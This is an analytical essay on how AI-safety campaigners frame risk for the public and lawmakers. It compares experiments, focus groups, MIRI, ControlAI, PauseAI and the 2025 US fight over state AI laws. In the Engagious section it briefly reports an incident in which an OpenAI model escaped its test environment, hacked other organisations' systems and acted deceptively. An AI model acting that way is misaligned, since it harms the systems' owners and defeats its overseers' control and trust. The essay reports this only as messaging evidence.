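*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's Manifund funding proposal, described a plan to split the sample, show each group a message about a different harm, and measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The published account uses the word "predictor", which leaves some doubt about whether the headline finding comes from comparing those groups. The finding could mean that reading about the environment made people more willing to act, or that the people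 most worried about the environment, many of whom have been signing petitions for years, were the most willing to act.

Chance affects the order more in the middle of the ranking than at the ends. If each participant read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers. With around a quarter of them signing, the difference between any two arguments' signing rates would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so neighbouring arguments could easily swap places if the trial were repeated.

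Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This result can't be purely experimental, because researchers can choose what people read but not whether it angers them. It also matches what the lab already thought. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a year before it published its findings, the lab listed five things a movement needs, starting with grievance, "the most obvious ingredient" of which is anger. Still, the finding suggests an experiment that safety campaigners ought to want, which would compare a warning that AI might one day destroy humanity with a warning that a named company is knowingly building something it may be unable to control. Only the second gives people someone to be angry with, and it also answers the old complaint from Gebru and colleagues about who is responsible.

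Social Change Lab also has a stake in the issue. Its article urges climate funders to support campaigns against data centres, and reports that over a third of the Climate Emergency Fund's grants for 2026 have gone to campaigners working on data centres and AI. The lab's funding proposal lists the same fund among its recent donors. These ties make the full tables more important than usual, though they are no reason to think anyone adjusted the results.

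A separate online experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, supports the same conclusion about the environment. Negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. However, the experiment measured opinions about policy and did not compare the environment with other harms.

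### Where the two rankings agree

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Country and date | United States, October 2025 | Britain, March 2026 |
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| What they compared | 18 messages on six themes | 11 arguments |
| What they measured | Choices of best and worst message | Willingness to act |
| Environmental harm | Not among the themes | First |
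| Jobs | First | Well below environmental harm |
| Extinction | Last | Last |

The agreement about extinction is fairly impressive because the two studies used different methods in different countries. Both tested short arguments on people who mostly hadn't gone looking for them, which is how most of the public comes across a campaign. I expect extinction to rank near the bottom of the next such test too, unless the message is much more vivid or something happens to make it more believable.

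The disagreement about jobs is harder to interpret. It may partly reflect the lack of an environmental message in the American test, since jobs might have come second if there had been one. But Social Change Lab says that jobs ranked *much* lower, and the most likely explanation is the one from the American focus groups, that people find the threat to their jobs compelling but treat it as a private problem. They can try to solve that problem by retraining, whereas people who live next to a data centre have no similar way to deal with it on their own.

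Respondents in the American test were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. That is a reason to give more weight to signature counts for each argument, if Social Change Lab publishes them.

In the American test, weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality, and large-scale job losses are still partly a forecast, so neither study supports a simple rule that present harms move people more than future ones. It may matter more whether a message touches something people already care about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public sees AI less as a separate problem than as one of many forces making life more pressured and less secure. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* makes a similar claim about Britain, where voters encounter AI through pricing algorithms, hiring tools and the software that sorts medical appointments. It also found that people who had stopped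 supporting the Labour Party since the 2024 election were more concerned about AI than those who had stayed.

### Three hundred marchers and 1,800 signatures

Advocates of opening with present harms sometimes point to two events from early 2026. On 28 February, about 300 people joined an AI safety march in London. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. They argue that present harms move the public more, since the largest AI safety protest in the world attracted fewer people than one planning dispute.

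The comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiments, partly because the march tested a joint message rather than one about extinction alone. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that chief executives publicly back a pause in developing advanced AI, according to PauseAI (2026), which campaigns for such a pause. But PauseAI's British branch organised the march with several other groups, including Pull the Plug, which *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as focused on AI's existing harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes a speaker who listed the marchers' concerns as "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity". The march was an early attempt at a coalition, so if a turnout of 300 is disappointing, it reflects on the joint message as much as on the one about extinction.

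Signing a petition is also far easier than crossing London on a Saturday. The 2023 pause letter, which warned about losing control of civilisation, collected more than 31,000 signatures, about seventeen times as many as the data centre petition. The ratio doesn't show how much more loss of control mobilises people, because the letter was open to the whole world and the petition concerned one town. The same objection applies to the original comparison.

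Petitions against data centres also vary widely in size. WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia* reports that more than 17,000 people signed one in Upper Merion, another Pennsylvania township. Using that petition would have made the contrast almost ten times as large.

Signatures do not necessarily decide the outcome either. In North Coventry, also in Pennsylvania, a developer dropped its plans for a data centre in February 2026, before formally applying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credits both early public discontent and the township's leadership. The township's board voted 3–2 to reject a proposal for the site, so the same level of protest would have failed if one member had voted differently.

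In that case, a few local officials could say no, and residents knew who they were. The London marchers had no such officials to press, because no comparable body decides on a worldwide pause in AI development. The ZNetwork article similarly points out that every data centre needs permits and officials willing to approve it, which gives organisers something to fight over at each stage. In Seattle, residents sent more than 96,000 emails to the city council before it adopted a moratorium. Some of that energy comes from the subject and some from having officials within reach, but we can't tell from crowd sizes how much each contributes. Extinction risk isn't a local planning matter, but safety campaigners could still ask people to press for something that a particular official can grant.

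A victory over a data centre may achieve little for people worried about AI itself. Residents object to noise, water use and electricity prices, and many would presumably be satisfied if the company built somewhere else. But Trippenbach and colleagues think public anger over a specific harm, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, can lead to general rules that would also help against catastrophic risks. These include safety tests before release, independent audits, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The researchers acknowledge that the process could stall at something shallow, such as an age limit for chatbots.

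One Dutch case partly supports their theory. In 2021 Meta proposed a data centre outside Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000 people, that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. The council approved it despite protests. Campaigners then won a council majority for a local party opposed to the project, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land, and Meta gave up in July 2022. The government later restricted the largest data centres to two sites nationwide. The local fight did lead to a national rule, but that rule only limits where companies may build and doesn't require them to test the systems they run there.

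### A script that moved from jobs to catastrophe

The most direct attempt to find an order for the two warnings came from Engagious, an American focus-group firm. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they lose interest, which shows researchers which sentences won them over. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds, in late July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

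Engagious began with a theory. A speaker should first talk about the AI problems people already have, then use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risks, and only then turn to regulation. The script that worked had four steps:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. A recent incident in which an AI system had got out of control.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause catastrophe or to gain power over others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
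4. Six specific rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would report incidents and keep a "kill switch", and the country would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

The first script, tested in July, lacked the second step. It asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, news spread of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked other organisations' systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of that incident, and reports that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants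 had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants began to mention *2001*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' reply about *The Day After*. A danger that had seemed like science fiction became easier to believe once people could connect it to a real event. The finding also bears on the 2023 quarrel over the chief executives who signed the extinction statement. Such executives were poor messengers, at least for the conservatives in these groups. The incident had the further advantage of not depending on anyone's authority.

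The evidence is still thin. Engagious does not report how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. The participants were not a random sample of the population, and people in a group influence one another. Participants were also reacting to a script in a room where someone had asked for their attention. Engagious did not measure whether anyone signed or joined anything.

Engagious also changed several parts of the script between the two rounds. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have reduced some scepticism and probably prompted some of the film references. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants hadn't applied to themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. The new claim scored much better, and slightly more so with liberals. Any of these changes, or a month of other news, could have contributed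 to the improvement. The incident is the most plausible cause of the change on catastrophic risk, because it was the part that addressed the doubt people had expressed. A proper test would have randomly given half the August groups the old version.

The order of the steps is even less certain. Engagious did not report trying a script that began with catastrophe, or one that left out present problems. So the test shows that a speaker can go from jobs to catastrophe without losing the audience, which is encouraging for coalition framing, but not that starting with jobs made catastrophe acceptable. The incident might have worked just as well in the first sentence.

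One result from July complicates the case for mentioning catastrophe at all. Participants supported the six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If the aim is public approval for incident reports and safety tests, present harms may be enough, and a third step that some listeners find implausible is an unnecessary risk. But people in a focus group give up nothing by approving. Worry about catastrophe might matter more when a company says the rules would eliminate jobs, or when campaigners ask for something more drastic, such as a halt to the most advanced development.

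The audience cared about which rules a message proposed. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A joint safety and ethics message that ended in a vague call for oversight would have disappointed both groups.

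### The test nobody has run

To find out whether the two warnings help or hurt each other, researchers need four groups: one that reads about a present harm, one about catastrophe, one about both, and one about neither. Hoes and Gilardi had no group that read about both. Best-worst scoring makes respondents choose between the messages, and Engagious had no group that heard only part of its script.

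Suppose everyone then gets the chance to sign the same petition, for independent audits of AI systems before release. Of those who read neither warning, 20% sign. The present-harm warning raises this to 26%, and the catastrophe warning raises it to 22%. If the two effects simply add up, 28% of the group that read both should sign:

20 + (26 − 20) + (22 − 20) = 28

The real figure for that group could turn out in several ways.

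| Signed after both warnings | Difference from the expected 28% | Difference from the present-harm warning alone (26%) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | +4 | +6 | The warnings reinforce each other |
| 27% | −1 | +1 | They overlap, but both together still work best |
| 23% | −5 | −3 | The catastrophe warning weakens the present-harm warning |

The first difference is the interaction, but the second should matter more to a campaigner. When 27% sign, the interaction is negative even though the joint message gets more signatures than any other, so that result is not evidence that the warnings undermine each other.

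The joint message in the last row slightly helps safety campaigners but hurts ethics campaigners. Adding catastrophe to a campaign on present harms lowers the result from 26% to 23%, while adding the present harm to a campaign on catastrophe raises it from 22% to 23%. Safety campaigners could therefore sincerely invite ethics campaigners into a coalition, and the ethics campaigners would have good reason to refuse.

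Such a study would have to be large. An interaction combines the random error of all four groups. With n people in each group and about a quarter of them signing, its standard error is roughly

√(4 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ n)

To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of four percentage points, researchers need to keep this error to about 1.4 points or less. That takes around 3,700 people per group, or nearly 15,000 in all, more than four times the size of Social Change Lab's trial. In its proposal to Manifund, the lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. At that price, recruiting 15,000 people would cost a little over $120,000. That is a lot for a small research group, but a movement that spends millions on advertising could easily afford it.

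The study would be worth the money only if it got several details right. People who read both warnings would read more text, so the other groups should also get neutral paragraphs to match the length. Half of the joint group should read about the present harm first and half about catastrophe first, which would finally test the order that Engagious recommends. The petition has to ask for something that both warnings support. A petition against a data centre, for example, would favour the environmental message regardless of how well either warning persuaded people.

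Researchers could also add a fifth group that reads a message saying catastrophe matters more than the present harm. If that group signed less often than the group that read both warnings side by side, the cause would be the ranking rather than the mention of extinction. Signing takes only a few seconds, so researchers could also test a more demanding action by inviting everyone to a public meeting two weeks later and recording who came.

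## Campaigns that lead with extinction: MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI

MIRI and ControlAI chose to lead with extinction in 2024, before either test had shown how badly that message does with the public. People they consulted had already warned them to tone it down.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, used to put technical research first. In the communications strategy it published on 29 May 2024, MIRI (2024) set out to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believes that AI smarter than humans would otherwise kill everyone. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, but it also wants to reach their advisers, especially on national security, and the general public. It planned a short book for general readers and left protests to other groups.

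Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published that book in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title leads with extinction, and the word "anyone" matters because it affects which policy would work. Governments could regulate careless companies and let the others continue if the danger came only from carelessness, but if it comes from whoever gets there first, only a worldwide halt would be enough.

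### Saying what one believes

MIRI gives three reasons for being blunt. First, many other organisations already bargain and build coalitions, and some of their staff privately agree with MIRI but say something milder in public. Second, audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, mild language won't move governments to do anything as drastic as a halt. MIRI accepts that some people may stop inviting it to meetings.

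In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so an advocate who treats extinction risk as a shameful belief teaches them to dismiss it. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that this might start within three years.

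Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for the book. He and his colleagues approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since most celebrities never replied and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Members of Congress praised the book in private but would not endorse it in public, which is more awkward for his argument. They belong to the audience MIRI most wants to reach, and they evidently still saw a downside to praising the book openly.

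MIRI also draws too strong a conclusion from the need for honesty. Being honest means not hiding your main concern or faking a different one, but it leaves campaigners free to choose which true thing to say first. Someone who worries about both jobs and extinction can open with jobs without misleading anyone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would be exaggerating if they used the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as their message. Soares's advice to say what you actually believe leads to MIRI's message only for people who share MIRI's confidence.

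### ControlAI's move from deepfakes to superintelligence

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tried both approaches. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's founding to October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices or videos of people made without their consent. It wanted the law to hold everyone in the supply chain liable, including the technology's developers.

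According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 UK legislators backed the policy, as did a global coalition mostly from outside the AI risk field. Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says the institute launched the coalition in February 2024, with supporters including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights organisations. The campaign was close to what Trippenbach and colleagues later recommended: a concrete harm, an identifiable victim, and a rule that extends to the developer.

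ControlAI gave up its short campaigns for a sustained one on superintelligence and extinction. Gabriel Alfour explains in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that the short campaigns helped to get funding started, and that ControlAI then raised money for the sustained campaign. That campaign began with traditional methods, which had unclear results. Alfour devised the plan that replaced them, in which staff brief every lawmaker they can reach about extinction and ask each one to take a public position. The "spectre" is a habit he sees in the safety community of finding respectable reasons not to mention extinction to politicians.

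In the comments under the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that ControlAI had run it mostly to slow AI down. Alfour rejected this and pointed to the harms the campaign had described, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. Nobody outside ControlAI can settle what its motives were, but the exchange shows that when a group opens with present harms that are not its main concern, people may later see the whole campaign as a pretext. An ethics group invited to join the next coalition has some reason to ask about the organisers' motives too.

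*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reproduces the new campaign's four-sentence statement in full. The statement first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

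When ControlAI showed this text to MPs and parliamentary staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, one of its advisers admits to having half believed them. But more than 100 parliamentarians have since signed.

| Date | What legislators backed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 – June 2024 | A ban on deepfakes | 64 |
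| By January 2026 | The superintelligence statement | 110+ |
| By 5 May 2026 | The same statement | 125 |
| 11 September 2026 | A letter supporting a ban on superintelligence | 70+ |

It is unclear when the briefings began. The adviser gives September 2024, ControlAI's page on its British work gives November, and Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 impact report*, counts results from December. Depending on the start date, the statement gained between six and eight supporters a month up to May 2026, while the deepfake campaign had gained about nine. The campaigns had different staff and requests, so the comparison is weak, but the figures give no sign that the extinction message recruited legislators faster than the present-harm message it replaced.

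### What a signature shows

By May 2026, 93 of the 125 signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 in the devolved legislatures. That makes roughly 46 MPs, or 7% of the 650 in the Commons.

Miotti, who founded ControlAI, reports that about one in two of the lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. The more exact figure is 48.5%, which excludes people who signed without a meeting. The rate for a random MP would probably be lower, because those who agree to a meeting are probably more interested than those who ignore the email. If each of the 160 or so meetings was with a different person who had not yet signed, the briefings produced about 78 signatures (160 × 0.485) and the other 47 came some other way.

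The assessment by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI won the support of 125 in sixteen months with about three people working on it. Both assessors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They also write that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts, which is hard to reconcile with the 64 legislators who had backed its deepfakes campaign months before. At least one of those legislators, the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton, appears among the supporters of both campaigns.

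Speed is a limited measure. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, one of the eight comparison campaigns, helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008. It had a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

A critic in the discussion under Alfour's essay tried to find out what the signatures meant to the MPs who gave them. He counted 35 MPs on the list in February 2026, picked five at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres. The sample is tiny, but this is the right kind of check. A signature shows that a lawmaker will tolerate having their name next to the word "extinction". It is weak evidence that the subject is a priority for them and that they would, for example, spend time on it or defy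 a party leader over it.

Alfour answered that he was claiming only that experts were wrong to say politicians could not hear this message. On that narrower point, his argument is stronger. He also cited two House of Lords debates from January 2026. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to prevent its development in Britain.

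Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed the statement, is the best evidence that signatures can lead to parliamentary action. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, with 11 MPs from three parties as co-sponsors. On 8 September he introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill, and private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

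ControlAI has recruited mostly backbenchers and peers, who can raise an issue but seldom decide policy. Government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies, while ControlAI had about one.

### Matching the message to the remedy

Wanting a worldwide halt may be a better reason for an organisation to lead with extinction than wanting to be honest. Halting frontier AI would cost companies and governments an enormous amount, and few people would accept that cost to prevent unfair loan decisions. Participants in the Engagious focus groups approved six moderate rules whether or not they feared catastrophe. So a campaign for incident reports doesn't need to mention extinction, but a campaign for a halt still might.

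Soares goes further and thinks people become suspicious when the proposed rules are too weak for the stated danger. His example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. By his account, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI threatened extinction and to ask for tough rules. If people really thought everyone was going to die, he writes, a request for annual reports would seem "fishy", and politicians would look for another motive, such as protecting big companies from competition.

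A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both readings. The book's endorsements later made the friend less sure about what people in Washington would listen to. But the friend pointed out that plain speaking in 2025 doesn't show what would have happened in 2023.

ControlAI's statement has the mismatch Soares warns about, yet lawmakers signed it. It opens with extinction and then asks for regulation that the government had already promised. Either the lawmakers didn't mind the mismatch, or they signed because the request was modest. ControlAI's Canadian campaign, which calls for a prohibition, offers some evidence that the request matters. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports more than 135 lawmakers briefed and more than 40 public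 supporters, or roughly three in ten rather than one in two. The Canadian statement had been public only since June, though, so the gap may close.

The case for the shutdown amendment rested partly on a nearer danger than extinction. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, although the text also defines superintelligence as a threat to national security. The message sensibly matches the remedy, since a minister's power to switch off a data centre would be useful in either emergency.

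MIRI also worries about what laws a coalition might win. It fears that policymakers would compromise on any law meant to prevent extinction until it was useless. A complete ban on deepfakes would have helped many victims, but a company could have fully complied with it and still continued building superintelligence.

Whether this is a good reason to avoid coalitions depends mostly on how much a modest law would achieve. In simplified form:

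expected benefit = chance of passing the law × share of the risk it removes

Suppose a halt would remove 80% of the risk but has a 5% chance of happening, while a law on testing and audits would remove 10% and has a 50% chance. The expected reduction in risk is 4% for the halt and 5% for the law, so a campaigner should join the coalition backing the law. If the law would remove only 2% of the risk, its expected reduction falls to 1%, and campaigning for the halt is better. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice of strategy depends on how much risk a modest law would remove. MIRI thinks ordinary regulation removes almost none of the danger. People who disagree with its strategy often disagree about that, and better evidence on messaging would not settle it.

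The formula also treats the two laws as separate. A modest law could make a halt easier by giving a regulator inspectors and emergency powers, or harder by letting politicians feel they had dealt with AI. MIRI asks for something between a modest law and a halt. It wants governments and labs to build an "off-switch", the international controls and procedures they would need to stop dangerous development if they later chose to. Many people who think extinction is unlikely could support that.

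### Half an hour with a lawmaker

The message tests measured how the general public responds to short texts, whereas a briefing gives an advocate half an hour or more with one person, who can object and get an answer. The audience at Harvard changed its estimates of existential risk over an evening, and an MP may do the same during a briefing. A campaign can therefore lead with extinction in Parliament and with something else on a leaflet.

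*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* describes MPs with two to five staff and no time to read technical papers. Many were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. The adviser had expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently, but found that a background in computing or an interest in environmental problems mattered more than party. As a rule, the adviser gives everyone the same message, because lawmakers talk to one another and notice when it changes. Alfour calls persuasion the easiest step, arguing that people already care about staying alive and most lawmakers have never heard the argument.

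ControlAI's success rate with lawmakers doesn't show that extinction is the best subject to raise with them, because it never briefed a comparable group on present harms or on both subjects together. One reader also objected that a politician may sign a vague statement after hearing the facts, but has to accept the whole worldview before voting for a law that costs an industry a lot of money.

The public matters too, as MIRI acknowledges, because elected politicians want to please voters. ControlAI reports that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to their lawmakers, about five each. The petition in ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, which also begins with extinction, has more than 200,000 signatures. Some people do act on this warning, but we don't know how many others saw it and did nothing, so we can't say whether it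 would do better than a petition about jobs.

### PauseAI, and the objections

PauseAI campaigns to the public. Its stated aim is to halt frontier AI development worldwide until people know how to do it safely and "under democratic control". One of its flyers bases its case on AI experts' warnings of extinction and says that ignoring them would be "stunningly reckless". PauseAI's website covers takeover scenarios and researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction, but also promises named companies have broken.

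These campaigns raise present harms with audiences that have a reason to care about them. PauseAI's *Communication strategy* lists unions as a target because their members' jobs are at risk and they are well organised. A pause is a convenient demand because people who fear redundancy and people who fear extinction can both want companies to stop building more powerful models. But unions would get less from it, because, as with the 2023 letter, a pause would leave employers free to use every system already on sale.

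One objection to all these campaigns is that talk of extinction makes people feel powerless. A parliamentarian interrupted ControlAI's adviser to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." The adviser now brings up possible next steps much earlier. Lawmakers have plenty of options, from asking for a debate to sponsoring an amendment. MIRI's strategy gives ordinary readers fewer, mainly asking them to talk to friends and family, share its material and vote with the danger in mind. The contact tools answer the objection better, as does the example of a maths teacher with no connections who helped to found PauseAI Australia. In the discussion *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, he reports that approaching politicians directly "actually works".

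Another objection is disbelief. Soares would answer a sceptic by asking what they know that the Nobel laureates and lab heads don't, and ControlAI's statement opens by citing the same authorities. That may work on legislators, who routinely rely on expert advice. It is risky with the public, because the chief executives' warnings did little to impress the conservatives in the Engagious groups. Alfour complains that the evidence he shows lawmakers most often, the 2023 extinction statement, is getting old and that its signatories have become less explicit.

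Protests with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, "can only rally so many people", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article argues that the movement sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into politics, and suggests that an attack on Sam Altman may have been a foreseeable result. PauseAI condemned the violence in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* and called for a peaceful movement "grounded in solutions not despair". That is the right aim, but a movement needs solutions its supporters can help bring about, and most people can do little to achieve a worldwide pause.

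Maxime Fournes, of PauseAI, blames low support on limited reach. He notes that the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, far more than PauseAI has, and says that prominent scientists such as Bengio keep their distance to protect a position in the middle. A lack of money and famous names only partly explains the low support, because residents who fight data centres seldom have much of either, though both would surely have brought more than 300 people to the London march.

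PauseAI and ControlAI are willing to back messages other than extinction. Both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broad statement that unions and family groups also supported, while ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still led with extinction in August 2026. The adviser's rule about consistency allows this, as long as a union member who signed the declaration could read the home page without feeling tricked.

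## The US fight over state AI laws: a shared goal without a shared message

In May 2025, a committee of the US House of Representatives added to President Trump's budget bill a clause that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Congress itself had passed hardly any AI rules. AI safety groups opposed the clause alongside unions, artists, civil rights lawyers and parents, though these allies never settled on a common message. On 1 July, the Senate struck out the clause by 99 votes to 1.

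The clause also covered "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include software that sets rents or screens job applicants. According to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), the clause would have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Supporters wanted those bills halted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations warned of a "patchwork" of rules that would affect even states with no AI laws, because companies want to sell one product nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

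### Who objected, and why

About 140 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to the House dated 19 May opposing a budget bill clause that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute signed it, as did Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaign on catastrophic risk. The signatories wrote about biased healthcare decisions, chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, and deepfake images of women and girls. They mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons near the end of a long list of abuses. They expected to disagree about other parts of the bill, but on this clause they wrote, "we are united".

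Other groups wrote separately, mostly about their own members. The AFL-CIO (2025) and other unions listed dangers by trade: secret algorithms that assign patients to nurses, warehouse employers who monitor workers in bathrooms, and attempts to replace federal staff with "shoddy AI systems". Artists feared losing state laws against deepfakes. Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) also defended proposals to make companies disclose their training material, since a songwriter may otherwise be unable to prove that a company used her songs. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, was concerned about discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment.

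The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a page attacking the Republican measure, collects more of these arguments. The Institute for Family Studies defended state bans on AI-generated child pornography, while the Consumer Federation of America called the moratorium a gift to Big Tech. Encode AI cited deepfake pornography and scams against elderly people. Of the ten, only Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his argument on how powerful AI might become. He believed it could fundamentally change the world within two years.

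The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, also kept extinction out of this argument. In its newsletter *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), the institute celebrated a victory for "American jobs, families and lives", and its president, Max Tegmark, called the clause a "Big Tech power grab". The same newsletter promoted an interview in which Tegmark warned that people were closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it, but the institute evidently saw that warning as separate from the debate over state laws.

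Senators heard a great deal about children, workers and artists, and very little about losing control of AI. The safety groups joined the alliance largely by using arguments that the other members were already making. We therefore can't learn from the campaign whether warnings about extinction help or hurt warnings about present harms.

### Agreeing on the result

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes this kind of cooperation in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), whose title is his term for it. People in a legal dispute, he writes, often agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two judges might both order a landlord to return a deposit because he never inspected the flat. One may think the law exists to protect rights and the other that it exists to increase welfare, but they don't have to settle that to decide the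 case. People who get stuck on an abstraction can make progress by becoming more specific.

Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extended the idea from courts to democratic discussion. His later essay *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also covers the reverse case, in which people agree on an abstraction such as freedom of speech but still disagree about what it requires. A declaration of common principles, like *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, is closer to the reverse case.

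Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They thought that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns could cooperate on a policy if their underlying disagreement looked intractable and the practical problem was urgent. One example was rules against AI disinformation, because a society's ability to tell what is true matters for both sets of concerns. They also pointed to the scientists who opposed missile defence systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

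The 2025 clause met both conditions. Nobody would settle the probability of human extinction between May and July, and the Senate was about to vote. The wording of three letters shows how much the groups had in common.

| | Demand Progress, 19 May | Human Artistry Campaign, 23 May | AFL-CIO, 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom state laws protect | People subject to automated decisions, children, deepfake victims | Artists and other creators | Workers in each trade, and the public |
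| Catastrophic risk | A clause on cyberattacks and biological weapons | No mention | No mention, though future harms are "difficult to predict" |
| What Congress has failed to do | Pass comprehensive protections | Set a federal baseline before overriding the states | Pass meaningful regulation, which leaves states as the "last line of defense" |

The bottom row contains the narrow reason that Sunstein's theory predicts. All three groups objected that Congress would remove protections without replacing them. Amodei made the same objection, complaining of no national policy "as a backstop". The conservative Heritage Foundation also objected, writing of "no federal safeguards to replace them", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

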